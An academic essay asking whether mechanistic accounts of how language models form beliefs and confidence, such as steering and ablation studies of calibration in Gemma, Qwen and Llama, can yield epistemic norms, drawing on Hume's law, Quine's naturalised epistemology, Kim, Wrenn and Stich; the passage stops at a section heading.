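# Can an account of how AI systems form beliefs tell us how they should form them?

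## Describing how beliefs form and judging how they should form

Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge and belief. Epistemologists have traditionally studied how people ought to form beliefs, while psychologists study how they do. Philosophers have long disputed whether psychology could answer epistemology's questions, and the dispute now extends to machine learning, where researchers can partly trace how a trained network arrives at an answer and a degree of confidence in it. A descriptive account covers how a person or machine forms and revises beliefs, but not whether it does so well. An epistemic norm is a rule for forming beliefs, or a standard by which beliefs or ways of forming them count as better or worse. The question is whether a descriptive account, however complete, could yield an epistemic norm.

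Suppose someone asks a language model for the birth year of a little-known chemist, and the model answers "1871" and adds that it is 90% sure. We describe this answer when we explain what in the network caused that year and that percentage to appear. We evaluate it when we ask whether the model reached it in a good way and whether 90% was reasonable given the information the model had. We prescribe when we recommend what the next version should do with such questions, such as state a lower figure, decline to answer, or look the chemist up.

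Evaluation and prescription are easy to confuse because traditional epistemology has done both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* explains, to call a belief justified is to appraise it as good or permissible from an epistemic point of view, but many epistemologists also want to tell people how to form beliefs. A favorable evaluation does not always support a prescription. Suppose the chemist really was born in 1871, but the model produced that year only because "1871" often appeared near the word "chemist" in its training text. The answer is true, but the method that produced it is poor. Similarly, a method that searches every parish register in Europe before answering might rate very highly for accuracy, but a quiz app should not use it.

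### How the answer comes about

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then rewrites these lists. In these layers, components called attention heads mix in information from earlier tokens, and components called MLP blocks work on each token's list separately. From the last token's list, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After "The chemist was born in", the token "18" might get 0.6 and "19" might get 0.2. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

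Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the network's layers compute. In pretraining, the designers adjust the weights so that the network gives high probability to the tokens that come next in an enormous body of text. In post-training, they adjust the weights further towards the answers and behaviour they want, for instance by using example dialogues and rewarding highly rated outputs. Designers do not normally program a procedure for working out birth years or stating confidence. The network acquires any such procedure in training, and researchers have to discover it afterwards.

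Researchers look for a model's beliefs in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. One tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to extract a piece of information from the activations. A researcher might ask a model a thousand birth-year questions, save the activations at the end of each answer, mark which answers were right, and train a classifier to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. If the classifier also does well on new questions, the activations carry information about correctness, but the network may not use that information.

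Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes three such interventions: ablation, which removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an average; patching, which copies in activations from a different run; and steering, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction. A mechanistic account identifies the parts responsible for a behaviour and explains how they produce it.

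Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used all of these interventions on a case very similar to the birth-year one. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer, Google DeepMind, trivia questions together with the answers it had already produced, and asked for its confidence. The results favoured the explanation that the model forms an assessment as it processes the answer and retrieves it later, rather than working out a figure only when it has to state one. Steering at the line break straight after the answer changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the position where the confidence is about to appear, the effect of steering peaked later, in layers 30 to 35.

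The researchers then tested what the line break carries by copying its activations from a run in which Gemma had stated low confidence into a run in which it had stated high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. It fell by more than it did from the general disruption of swapping activations between two high-confidence runs. Other tests restored or disturbed the confidence only partially, so the line break is probably one route among several. Kumaran and colleagues describe the process as self-evaluation, which could mislead, because finding that a network rates its own answer doesn't establish whether the rating is any good.

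### Scoring a degree of confidence

A credence is a degree of confidence in a statement, given as a probability from 0 to 1. We can treat the model's "90%" as a credence of 0.9 that the chemist was born in 1871. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs in any full sense, but the scoring uses only the number. This credence is separate from the probability that the network gave to the tokens of "1871" as the next piece of text, and the two can differ.

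The Brier score is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the chemist was born in 1871, the model scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the year was 1868, it scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A model that had said 50% would have scored 0.25 either way. The score for a batch of answers is the average, which confident mistakes raise quickly. Such mistakes are common in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion weights that were post-trained to follow instructions state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

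The arithmetic here is purely descriptive, since it takes a stated number and a date of birth and returns another number. It becomes an evaluation when someone adopts the standard that a lower score is better and that squared error is the error that matters.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morals move without notice from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. He argued that an "ought" expresses a new relation, so the writer must explain how it could follow from premises that do not contain it. The same point applies to belief. A description of how a network arrived at 90% confidence does not, without a further premise, show that it ought to have been less sure.

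Philosophers now use "Hume's law" to mean that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. This claim is controversial. Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* gives a long list of philosophers who have defended some form of it and another of those who have rejected some form. Elizabeth Anscombe and Arthur Prior appear on both lists.

*Barriers to Entailment*, Charles Pigden's (2025) review of Russell's book of the same name, sets out Prior's best-known counterexample to the claim that facts alone cannot entail norms. "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails, by ordinary logic, that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If that either-or sentence is normative, a fact has entailed a norm. If it is not normative, adding the premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England gives two factual premises that together entail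 that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument doesn't help us find out how to treat New Zealanders, and Russell's repair of the law explains why. In the standard logic of obligation, something ought to be so if it is so in every ideal world, meaning every possible course of events that meets the relevant standard. If we change which worlds count as ideal but keep all the actual facts the same, the statement about tea stays true, but a statement about what ought to happen may become false. When the premises must stay true under such a change but the conclusion might become false, the premises do not entail the conclusion.

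The same reasoning applies to the chemist. We can keep every weight and activation in the network, all the text it learned from, and the chemist's true date of birth fixed, and change only the ideal we judge the model by. "The model should have stated a lower figure" is true if the ideal is that models never claim more than 50% confidence on obscure dates, and false if it is that they always commit themselves boldly. More detail about the network would not settle which verdict is right, because that detail would stay fixed too.

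Russell's version of the law has an exception for premises that guarantee the conclusion whichever worlds count as ideal. The most important case is the principle that "ought" implies "can". If a system cannot do something, it is not true that it ought to do it, so a finding about the limits of a mind can rule out a norm. The philosopher Richard Grandy, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks epistemology would have much to learn from psychology if psychologists knew more about how beliefs form. His main reason is that no one should fault people for failing to follow strategies that their minds cannot carry out. The exception matters less for a trained network, because the next version may be able to do what this one cannot.

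Hume's law also leaves open that there are facts about how one ought to form beliefs, and even that those facts depend wholly on natural ones. It restricts only what one can deduce from what, so it does not make norms matters of taste. Pigden points out that Russell proves in the same way that no substantive claim about the future follows from claims about the past, and nobody infers from this that claims about the future are neither true nor false.

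### What an end adds

An instrumental norm has the form "if you want this end, use this means". Hume himself gave reason a job of roughly this kind, since it can discover causes and effects and so find the means to something a person already wants. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, has the example of someone who decides to give up smoking, for whom it would be rational to stop buying cigarettes. For the birth-year model the reasoning might run:

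1. Damping certain components lowers the model's average Brier score.
2. The designer wants the lowest average Brier score.
3. Whoever wants an end ought to take an effective means to it.
4. So the designer ought to damp those components.

Line 1 is a finding about the network, and line 2 is a fact about the designer. Line 3 introduces the "ought". Way warns that its principle is too simple as it stands, because if the only means to an end would be wicked or crazy, one ought not to take it. Uncertainty about the means complicates the principle further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* notes that some philosophers see decision theory as part or all of the answer. On this view, decision theory is a theory of which means to choose for given ends, based on one's credences about what each would achieve.

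Even with a better version of line 3, the argument depends on a goal it doesn't justify. A company that wanted users to accept answers without checking them could use the same four steps to conclude that it ought to raise the model's stated confidence. The science would be just as useful to that company, since Kumaran and colleagues raised Gemma's stated confidence by steering as readily as they lowered it.

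The old philosophical question of how beliefs should form has become a practical one for designers of AI systems. People have only limited control over how their own brains form beliefs, but a designer can alter the process itself, by retraining a network or by intervening on it while it runs, and must choose an objective for the alteration. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, faced this choice when they tried to reduce overconfidence in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For wrong answers, the researchers ran the exchange again with the correct answer in place of the model's own. They used the cases in which this sharply lowered the model's tendency to give high ratings to trace which components produced that tendency. A small group, mainly in the middle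 and late layers, produced most of it. Cutting 3,000 of the more than half a million connections removed about three quarters of the tendency.

They then intervened on the ten leading components while the models rated their answers, and measured the results by Brier score and calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. On one set of questions, Llama started with a calibration error of 0.570 and a Brier score of 0.495. Overwriting the components' activity with an average reduced the calibration error to 0.018 and the Brier score to 0.161. Steering at medium strength reduced them to 0.063 and 0.146.

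Both repairs are large improvements, but overwriting is better on calibration and steering is better on the Brier score. The rankings can differ because a model that gets a fifth of its answers right is perfectly calibrated if it always reports 20% confidence, even though those ratings are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen, on the same questions, one steering strength was best on both measures, so designers will not always have to choose between them. When they do, tracing the components in finer detail would not settle which repair to prefer.

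Philosophers disagree about where the missing premise could come from, and about whether anything is missing. Views in naturalised epistemology hold that the theory of knowledge should use empirical science or become part of it. The most radical of these, full replacement, holds that every legitimate question of epistemology can be handed over to science. Readers commonly find this view in W. V. Quine's 1969 proposal to settle for psychology. Quine later treated norms of belief as a branch of engineering, concerned with the means to true belief and successful prediction. Stephen Stich defends partial naturalism, the view that we can use science to find out which ways of reasoning serve a given goal, but not to choose the goal. Other philosophers try to derive the goal of truth from facts about creatures, either from what any creature with desires needs or from the function of beliefs. Some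 hold that the norms of belief apply regardless of how minds work, much as Gottlob Frege and Edmund Husserl held that the laws of logic do not depend on psychology.

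## Quine's two proposals: psychology in place of epistemology, and epistemology as engineering

### The argument of 1969

In a lecture in Vienna in 1968, the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that epistemologists stop trying to rebuild science out of sense experience and study how people actually arrive at it. *Epistemology Naturalized* (Quine, 1969), the published version of the argument, begins with the project he wanted to give up. Descartes had hoped to put science on foundations that no one could doubt. Empiricists from Locke onwards looked for those foundations in sense experience, which left them with two jobs. The "doctrinal" job was to derive truths about the physical world from truths about experience without losing certainty. The "conceptual" job was to define words for physical things, such as "body", in terms of what we see, hear and feel.

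Quine thought Hume had already shown that the doctrinal job was impossible. "Grass is green" covers far more grass than anyone has looked at, and we can't deduce the color of the rest from the blades we have observed. Quine saw no progress on this problem since Hume, and wrote that "the Humean predicament is the human predicament."

The conceptual project looked more hopeful, because someone who cannot prove a statement about the world might still translate it into terms of experience. Rudolf Carnap came nearest in 1928, when he tried to define the concepts of science using only experience, logic and set theory. Quine objected that only a large batch of statements together implies anything about experience, so a single statement has no sensory equivalent. For example, "There is a table in the next room" implies that I will see a table only if I also assume that I go in, the light is on, my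 eyes are working and nobody has moved it. If I see no table, I can keep the statement and give up one of the other assumptions.

Carnap could still have offered a looser reconstruction that linked science to experience without translating one into the other. But the advantage of reconstruction over psychology was that a translation would have shown we could do without physical terms. Without translation, the philosopher only invents a way to get from experience to science, and Quine saw no reason to prefer it to the way people actually do. "Why not settle for psychology?" he asked. The psychologist studies a human being who receives a "meager input", such as patterns of light on the retina, and in time produces a "torrential output", a description of the three-dimensional world and its history. Like earlier epistemologists, Quine wanted to see how evidence relates to theory and how far theory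 goes beyond it.

Quine best supported the proposal in a later essay, where he argued that we learn to talk about the world through the same channels by which observation supports what we say. A child learns the word "red" by hearing it when she and her parent can both see something red, which is also when she has good evidence for saying "This is red". She goes on to form new sentences by analogy with old ones, and eventually learns the language of scientific theory. The evidential relation, Quine wrote, is "virtually enacted" in the learning. If he was right, a scientist who traces how the child learned has also traced her evidence, leaving nothing further for the epistemologist to find.

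### Causes and justification

The best-known objection came from Jaegwon Kim's *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?* (1988). Kim agreed that no one can deduce science from experience but denied that this was a reason to turn to psychology. Descartes had asked which beliefs are worthy of acceptance, and deducing them from indubitable foundations was only one way to answer. Quine's argument does not rule out looking for justification in the way beliefs support each other, starting from beliefs with only some initial credibility, or allowing steps that make a conclusion probable rather than certain.

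The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply by Hilary Kornblith, a later naturalist, who thinks the more lenient theories have failed too. He argues that the more we loosen the requirements to fit what we already think we are justified in believing, the less we learn from the theories, until their advice is to go on believing more or less what we already did. This criticism may be fair, but a theory that gives uninformative advice about justification is still a theory of justification rather than a part of psychology.

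Kim's main point was that a causal relation is not yet a relation between evidence and theory. The regularities that lead from stimulation to belief, he argued, will vary from species to species, including any nonbiological ones, but how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis will not. Suppose one kind of animal flees at every rustle in the grass and another, in the same field, ignores them all. A rustle is equally good evidence of a predator for both, and someone who knew everything about how each animal responds would still have to work out how good that evidence is. Kim concluded that Quine had changed the subject, and he wondered why an epistemologist who had given up on justification should take up psychology rather than ornithology.

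Quine's argument about learning is a partial answer, since it gives a reason to choose psychology. But children learn to rely on bad evidence the same way they learn to rely on good evidence. A girl who hears "It's going to rain" whenever her grandmother's knee aches may learn to say it herself when the knee aches, whether or not aching knees predict rain. To judge whether the ache is good evidence, someone has to compare the forecasts with the weather and count a match as success.

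Donald Davidson made a related objection. He held that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, so the stimulation of nerve endings can cause a belief but never justify it. Chen (2025), in *Quine's naturalism*, replies that surely I can know that John was there because I saw him. This is a good answer to Davidson, because seeing John does seem to be both a cause of the belief and a reason for it. It helps less against Kim, because a vivid hallucination of John could cause the same belief. We count only the sighting as a reason because we already think that seeing is a good way to find out who was there.

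Kim also argued that attributing beliefs to a creature requires applying norms of rationality to it. If he is right, a purely descriptive science of belief would have nothing to study.

### Circularity and self-defeat

Other critics objected that it seems circular to consult psychology, itself a science, about whether science deserves our trust. This objection applies whether or not psychology can supply norms. Quine agreed that such circularity would be a mistake for anyone who hoped to validate science from outside, but he had given up that hope. He also thought that doubts about the senses arise within science. When a stick looks bent in water, we call the bend an illusion because we already believe in straight sticks. A sceptic who uses common-sense physics to raise a doubt cannot object when others use it to reply.

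The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two responses. Laurence BonJour says a sceptic can ask whether our reasons are good enough without mentioning illusions, and Barry Stroud says the mere possibility of illusion is enough to raise the doubt. Both seem right about the sceptic, though Quine said he was not trying to refute scepticism.

Quine's favourite image for the alternative, borrowed from Otto Neurath, was of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea while staying afloat in it. Chen develops this into a distinction between a chain of reasoning that leads straight back to its starting point, which he thinks is vicious, and a network of beliefs that support one another, which need not be. That distinction would not persuade someone who doubts the whole network. Richard Foley offers a better defence, which is that a method can produce evidence against its own reliability. For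 example, psychologists discovered visual illusions partly by using their own vision. So a test that a method can fail gives us some information even when we have to use the method to run it.

In 1969 Quine found "some encouragement in Darwin", because creatures that are "inveterately wrong in their inductions" tend to die before they reproduce. He later granted that this could not justify induction, since biologists rely on induction to support Darwin's theory. He assumed that induction works and used the theory to help explain why. This circularity is easier to avoid with a language model, because researchers can judge the model's methods by their own, but it returns if they use the same model to do the judging.

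The charge of self-defeat concerns naturalists' own arguments. Mark Kaplan observed that naturalists argue against armchair philosophy and expect readers to find their arguments cogent. He saw no way for readers to judge this except by using the intuitions about good reasoning that naturalists disparage. Kornblith replies that principles of good reasoning must be reliable, but that nobody has to know from the armchair that they are. Harvey Siegel objects that this reply assumes that reliability is what makes reasoning good, and that a naturalist must either presuppose this theory or defend it by methods that naturalism rules out.

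Quine may be able to answer this objection, because he counted common sense and mathematics as parts of science and drew no sharp line between science and philosophy. He may never have meant to exclude careful reflection, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not say clearly how much of the older method would survive. This answer is not available if psychology fully replaces epistemology, because a purely descriptive psychologist could report that readers of the 1969 essay found its argument convincing, but not that they were right to.

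### Norms as engineering

In 1986, replying to the philosopher Morton White, Quine denied that he had ever meant to drop norms. He called normative epistemology "a branch of engineering" and "the technology of truth-seeking", or, more cautiously, of prediction. Like engineers, people who want to improve their beliefs can use any scientific finding that helps. They can use psychology against wishful thinking and mathematics against the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of red at roulette makes black more likely. His favourite example was the finding that information about the world reaches us only through our sense receptors, which he took as a warning against telepaths and soothsayers.

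Quine added that a norm of this kind "becomes descriptive when the terminal parameter is expressed", meaning the end that the technology serves. Adding "if you want true beliefs about the future" to "You ought not to consult soothsayers" turns what sounds like a command into a claim that consulting soothsayers does not lead to such beliefs. This is the same instrumental argument as the one about the birth-year model, with truth or prediction as the goal instead of the designer's goal of a low Brier score. Quine said that no question of ultimate value arises here, whereas one does in morals.

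Such norms can change as the science changes. Quine endorsed the old empiricist slogan that nothing is in the mind that was not first in the senses. Much recent work in developmental psychology counts against this slogan, since it suggests that infants have some assumptions about the world that they did not get from their senses. Quine could have accepted such a finding and revised the slogan, as engineers revise a building code.

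Chen collects the more specific norms that Quine recommended over the years. Under these norms, we should test hypotheses by whether they predict observations, and prefer those that are simple, general, modest, precise and open to refutation, and that disturb as few of our existing beliefs as possible. Quine knew that these virtues can conflict. Two scientists who weigh them differently may accept different theories on the same evidence. Einstein and Poincaré, for example, differed in how ready they were for radical change. If the goal is prediction, an engineer can look for the right weighting empirically, by asking which one has led to the most successful predictions.

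### What Quine meant in 1969

The engineering view looks like a retreat from Quine's earlier essay, though philosophers disagree about whether it was one. Quine repeatedly assured Hilary Putnam that he had not meant to rule out norms, but Putnam could find no other way to read what Quine had written. In *The Epistemology of "Epistemology Naturalized"*, Roth finds it ironic that Quine's earlier essay became canonical when both supporters and opponents of naturalism deny that it makes a plausible case.

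Johnsen (2005), in *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"*, thinks that almost everyone has misread Quine's essay, and blames Quine's exposition. According to Johnsen, Quine used "epistemology" in the essay to mean attempts to find logical or definitional links between observation and theory. Quine proposed to abandon only these attempts, so he misled his readers when he described the proposal as a "surrender of the epistemological burden to psychology". On this reading, psychologists find out which norms people follow when they form theories. For example, even a casual observer deciding whether he has seen one dog twice or two dogs tends to choose the simpler account. Philosophers then add that the norms we follow are the ones we ought to follow, because nobody can step outside our whole method of theorising to check whether another method would lead to more truths.

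Chen also thinks that Quine wanted to reform epistemology, and cites his statement that it "still goes on" in a new setting. He rejects Susan Haack's view that Quine combined a modest naturalism with a revolutionary one and never reconciled them. In 1970 Quine spoke of seeking the causal mechanism of our knowledge "and not a justification of that knowledge in terms prior to science". Kim cites this line for the opposite reading, but it gives Chen's some support, because the words "in terms prior to science" suggest that Quine had given up only the kind of justification that was supposed to come before science. Still, Quine also wrote of surrendering the burden to psychology, and Haack's view probably fits the text best.

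Johnsen's reading also gives Quine a different argument for norms, but that argument relies partly on the engineering view. People form beliefs in many regular ways, including the gambler's fallacy, so if our practice is to supply the norms, we need a way to tell which parts of it deserve to be norms. Quine picked scientific method. The obvious reason to prefer it to the gambler's fallacy is that it leads to better predictions, and that reason depends on the end Quine named in 1986.

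### How much the engineering view settles

In *Epistemology as Engineering?*, the most detailed assessment of the view, Wrenn (2006) distinguishes seven complaints that philosophers run together when they say that science cannot be normative, and finds that Quine has an answer to four. Scientific theories can commit us to evaluations, to prescriptions, and to advice about how to reach a goal. Anyone who accepts Newton's mechanics has to count a rocket with enough fuel to reach escape velocity as better for going into space than one without, even if nobody wants to go. Similarly, hammers make bad aircraft wings for purely causal reasons, and would even if no one had ever thought of using them that way.

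One of Wrenn's examples concerns the methods of science. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow in the brain, but neurons process information with electrical signals. Neuroscientists recorded both at once, in work published in 2001, and found that blood flow tracked the signals arriving in an area and the processing within it, but not the signals the area sent out. They learned from this fact about brains how they ought to use fMRI, which is good for finding areas that are receiving or processing signals but poor for finding areas that are sending them.

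The remaining objections are about goals. Wrenn compares two pieces of advice: people who want to get the most out of their dinner should eat with friends, and people who want to get the most out of their heroin should take it with friends. Both may be correct about means, but only one of the goals is worth having. Engineers can show that one goal helps achieve another, but not that anything is worth pursuing for its own sake, or that a norm applies to people whatever they want. Some philosophers believe the norms of evidence apply in this way.

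Wrenn does not insist that epistemologists must establish these things. Bridge designers take for granted that bridges are worth building, and epistemologists might take for granted that truth is worth pursuing. He also thinks it trivially true that promoting epistemic ends is epistemically good, so an epistemologist who aims at truth does not have to defend that choice each time. He objects that Quine moved from the claim that science can provide advice about means to the claim that epistemology needs nothing more, apparently only because science provides nothing more. Hookway, in *Naturalism and Rationality*, also asks whether some epistemic evaluation concerns ends rather than means. Among later naturalists, Stich criticizes Quine over the choice of goal, and Kornblith tries to show that anyone with desires has reason to care about truth.

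### Two networks trained on the same text

Imagine two language models, A and B, with the same design and the same training text. Their weights started at different random values, so they learned different ways of answering questions. Asked when a little-known chemist was born, A answers "1871" with 90% confidence and B answers "1868" with 60%. Suppose researchers have a complete causal account of both models, covering how every training passage affected every weight and how each weight contributes to the answer. They find that A produces "1871" because the number often appeared near the word "chemist". In B, one group of components retrieves the year the chemist died, another retrieves his age at death, and a third subtracts the age from the year.

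Most people would say that B has the better method. If full replacement is right, the complete causal account must either contain the grounds for this judgment or show that there was no real question. The account does contain many differences between the networks. For example, A uses fewer components, and B's answer, unlike A's, would have been different if the chemist's obituary had been missing from the training text. We could use either difference as a standard, ranking A first for economy or B first for relying on a document about the right person. But choosing the second standard brings in a view about what counts as evidence for a date of birth. This is Kim's objection applied to one of his nonbiological species.

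The account of the networks also leaves out whether either answer is true. If the newspaper had misprinted the chemist's age, B would work in the same way but give the wrong year. To calculate how often each network is right, we have to add facts about the world, such as the true birth year of every chemist. Suppose A is right about 95% of famous chemists and 20% of obscure ones, while B is right about 85% and 60%. B then looks better to a historian of minor chemists, and A looks better to the writer of a general quiz. Which network is better depends on which chemists matter, and we can't work that out from the added facts.

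Kim still thinks that norms depend on facts. He holds that two beliefs alike in every factual respect cannot differ in whether they are justified. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. If B's way of forming beliefs is better than A's, some factual difference between them, or between their circumstances, must make it better. This is compatible with his objection to Quine. A complete description of the networks and the world would include the facts that make B's method better, but someone could read all of it without learning which facts those are.

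Johnsen's version of Quine does little better here. If a thinker's norms are the ones it already follows, then A ought to rely on nearby words and B ought to subtract ages from dates, so both are reasoning as they should. If the standard is human scientific practice, B probably ranks higher, since historians also work from records of the person. But that ranking depends on both a description of historians and the claim that we should reason as they do. Quine accepted our own method because we have no standpoint outside it, but that reason does not apply to A's and B's methods, which we can judge from outside.

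The engineering view does rank A and B. If the goal is to get as many obscure chemists' birth years right as possible, B beats A by 60% to 20%, and this is a matter of fact, as Quine said it would be.

### The training objective as a terminal parameter

People who train networks state their goal as a formula. In pretraining, the usual objective is to minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the error for a token is 0.51 if the network gave it a probability of 0.6, and 1.61 if the network gave it 0.2. In 1992 Quine called normative epistemology "the technology of anticipating sensory stimulation", which comes close to describing pretraining if we treat incoming text as the stimulation. Given this formula, we can find out which of two networks is better by running both on new text and comparing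 their average errors.

The formula measures prediction, though, and Quine moved easily between prediction and truth. A network can predict text well while favouring a falsehood. Suppose that the chemist was born in 1868 but that nine documents in ten, copying an old mistake, say 1871. For simplicity, treat each year as a single token. A network that gives 0.9 to 1871 and 0.1 to 1868 has an average error of about 0.33 on those documents. A network that gives 0.9 to the true year and 0.1 to the false one has an average error of about 2.08. The first network does much better on the pretraining objective, although it strongly favours the false year. Quine had in mind the prediction of observations, where a false theory may eventually lead us to expect something that does not happen, but a network that predicts documents may only ever encounter more copies of the mistake.

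We can also doubt that a training objective is terminal. An end is terminal, in the ordinary sense, if people do not pursue it for the sake of something else, and developers rarely want a low average error for its own sake. They want a model that answers questions well, or one that people will pay for, which is why they go on to post-training. The high ratings rewarded in post-training are not terminal either. If the raters turn out to like confident answers, right or wrong, a developer who cares about accuracy will change the raters' instructions.

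A training objective is therefore more like the specified strength of a bridge's steel than like the bridge's purpose. Developers can ask whether meeting the objective leads to what they want, and replace it if it does not. On Wrenn's account, this is the part of evaluating goals that science can do. It continues until the developers reach something they want for its own sake or stop asking.

The end belongs to the developers, at least to begin with. Quine was writing about people who improve their methods to reach their own ends. With a language model, a company's staff choose the objective, and raters' preferences help determine what it rewards. The objective shaped the network's weights, but a network in use need not calculate its training error or aim to reduce it. When we say that A "ought" to have given 1871 a lower probability, and mean that this would have served the objective, we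 are advising the developers about what to change. Some philosophers would say that a thing can acquire an end from what it was selected to do, but this claim needs a theory of functions, which Quine's remarks about engineering do not contain.

Users also have ends, which can differ from a developer's. A developer may train for the answers that users rate most highly, and users may prefer A because its answers sound confident. A genealogist with an obscure chemist in the family wants the right year and would do better with B. Judging by their own ends, the two can rank the networks in opposite orders without being mistaken about how the networks work or how often they are right. The engineering view lets us check both rankings, but it gives us no way to choose between them unless the developer and the genealogist share some further end.

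## Stich's argument that science cannot choose what good reasoning is for

Stephen Stich, a philosopher at Rutgers University, thought scientists can find out which ways of reasoning lead to a goal, but can't settle a disagreement like the one between the developer and the genealogist by choosing the goal for them. He also thought that most people, on reflection, would see no reason to choose truth. He gave a separate argument for each claim, though readers often confuse the two. His argument from diversity begins with the fact that people reason in different ways. Psychologists can describe these ways, but their descriptions don't rank them. His argument from idiosyncrasy concerns justification and truth. He argued that each is one of many similar notions, and that we care about it rather than the others only because of an accident of culture. Someone can accept the argument from diversity,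 which limits what science can do for epistemology, and still believe that truth is worth having.

### Different ways of reasoning

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and Richard Nisbett had found that intelligent people under no pressure often reason badly. For example, many ignore base rates, or how common something is in general. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1991), which summarizes two chapters of his 1990 book of the same name, Stich recalls that these findings made him wonder how to help people reason better. He divided the problem into an empirical question about which interventions would change how people reason and a normative question about which changes would be improvements.

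Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, compared ways of reasoning with languages. A child who learns English would have learned Korean if she had grown up in Korea, and we may pick up some of our ways of reasoning from the people around us much as we pick up a language. Stich admitted that the evidence for this was fragmentary. Most of us think one language is about as good as another, but few of us think this about ways of reasoning.

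A complete psychology would explain good and bad reasoning alike. Stich (1993), in *Naturalizing Epistemology*, cites a clinical paper on Capgras' delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced someone close to the patient. Suppose that psychologists explain in full how one woman came to believe that her husband was an impostor, and how her sister came to believe that he was the same man as ever. Each explanation covers what the believer saw and remembered, and what happened in her brain. We would trust the sister's way of forming beliefs, but not because of the explanations, which describe both beliefs in the same terms.

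One way to get a ranking from human practice is to use people's considered standards. Nelson Goodman proposed that we justify rules of inference by adjusting them to the inferences we accept, and the inferences to the rules, until the two agree. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Stich and Nisbett objected that a bad rule can survive this process. Many people reason by the gambler's fallacy, for example, and probably still accept it when someone states the principle and asks them to reflect. Henry Coppée taught a version of it in an 1874 logic textbook.

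Defenders of reflective equilibrium can count only experts' standards, or ask people to also take their other philosophical views into account. Stich replies that experts could also settle on a foolish rule, perhaps under the influence of an ideology, and that many people's philosophical views are outlandish.

Philosophers more often start by working out what "justified" means, then ask whether our reasoning meets that standard. Stich objects that we probably acquired the standard in the same way as the reasoning. He cites Hallen and Sodipo, who argued in 1986 that Yoruba speakers in West Africa distinguish what a person has witnessed (*mo*) from what she has inferred or heard from others (*gbagbo*), rather than knowledge from merely true belief. Most of what English speakers call scientific knowledge is therefore not *mo*. Even if Yoruba reasoning met Yoruba standards and English reasoning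 met English ones, that would not tell anyone how to reason.

Some followers of Wittgenstein reply that justification has to stop somewhere, and that anyone who asks why she should hold justified beliefs has not understood the word "justified". Stich agrees that justification has to stop somewhere, but thinks it can go further than this, because we can judge our standards by other values. For example, we can ask whether justified beliefs make people happier or help them predict and control nature.

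Critics have also questioned how diverse human reasoning is. *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism* (Labinaz, 2016) reports Nenad Miščević's objection that people in the classic experiments tended to make the same mistakes, which suggests that they reasoned in the same way. Nisbett later found that Westerners tended to classify objects and apply rules to them, while East Asians paid more attention to context, though other researchers have criticised that work. Stich's argument does not need much actual diversity, however. If everyone committed the gambler's fallacy, we could still ask whether to stop, and a description of how everyone reasons would not answer the question.

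L. Jonathan Cohen had a different doubt. He thought there may be several reasonable systems of ethics, because people can value different possible worlds, but there is only one actual world to know. In *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, his reply to four critics, Stich (1991) wrote that he suspected Cohen was "on to something" and did not know how to respond. One response is that a single world still leaves open which facts are worth finding out and how many mistakes to risk. For example, the imagined models A and B answer questions about the same chemists, but we still had to decide which chemists mattered.

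### Which question lies beyond science

Stich made his most direct attack on full replacement in 1993, calling it Strong Naturalism and attributing it to Quine. He calls the project "simply incoherent" because carrying it out could not give us what we want from a theory of knowledge. "Incoherent" seems too strong for the project of describing how people form theories, which psychologists can carry out. The word fits only the further claim that such a description would answer every epistemological question. Stich prefers partial naturalism, which he calls Weak Naturalism.

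Stich thought scientists couldn't settle which goal to use in assessing a way of reasoning. Someone must "determine which goal or goals are of interest for the assessment at hand", and he calls this step "fundamentally normative". Labinaz, who quotes both phrases, adds that empirical inquiry cannot tell us what people's goals should be. Stich's phrase is narrower, since it concerns only the goal of one assessment. The historian of minor chemists and the writer of a general quiz can therefore assess A and B by different goals, and neither has to show that everyone should share hers.

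The narrower claim also has a difficulty. The question of which goals interest the historian looks psychological, and a psychologist could answer it by interviewing her. But if she were torn between two goals, neither the interview nor any other scientific finding would settle which one to adopt.

### Pragmatism and Simon's programs

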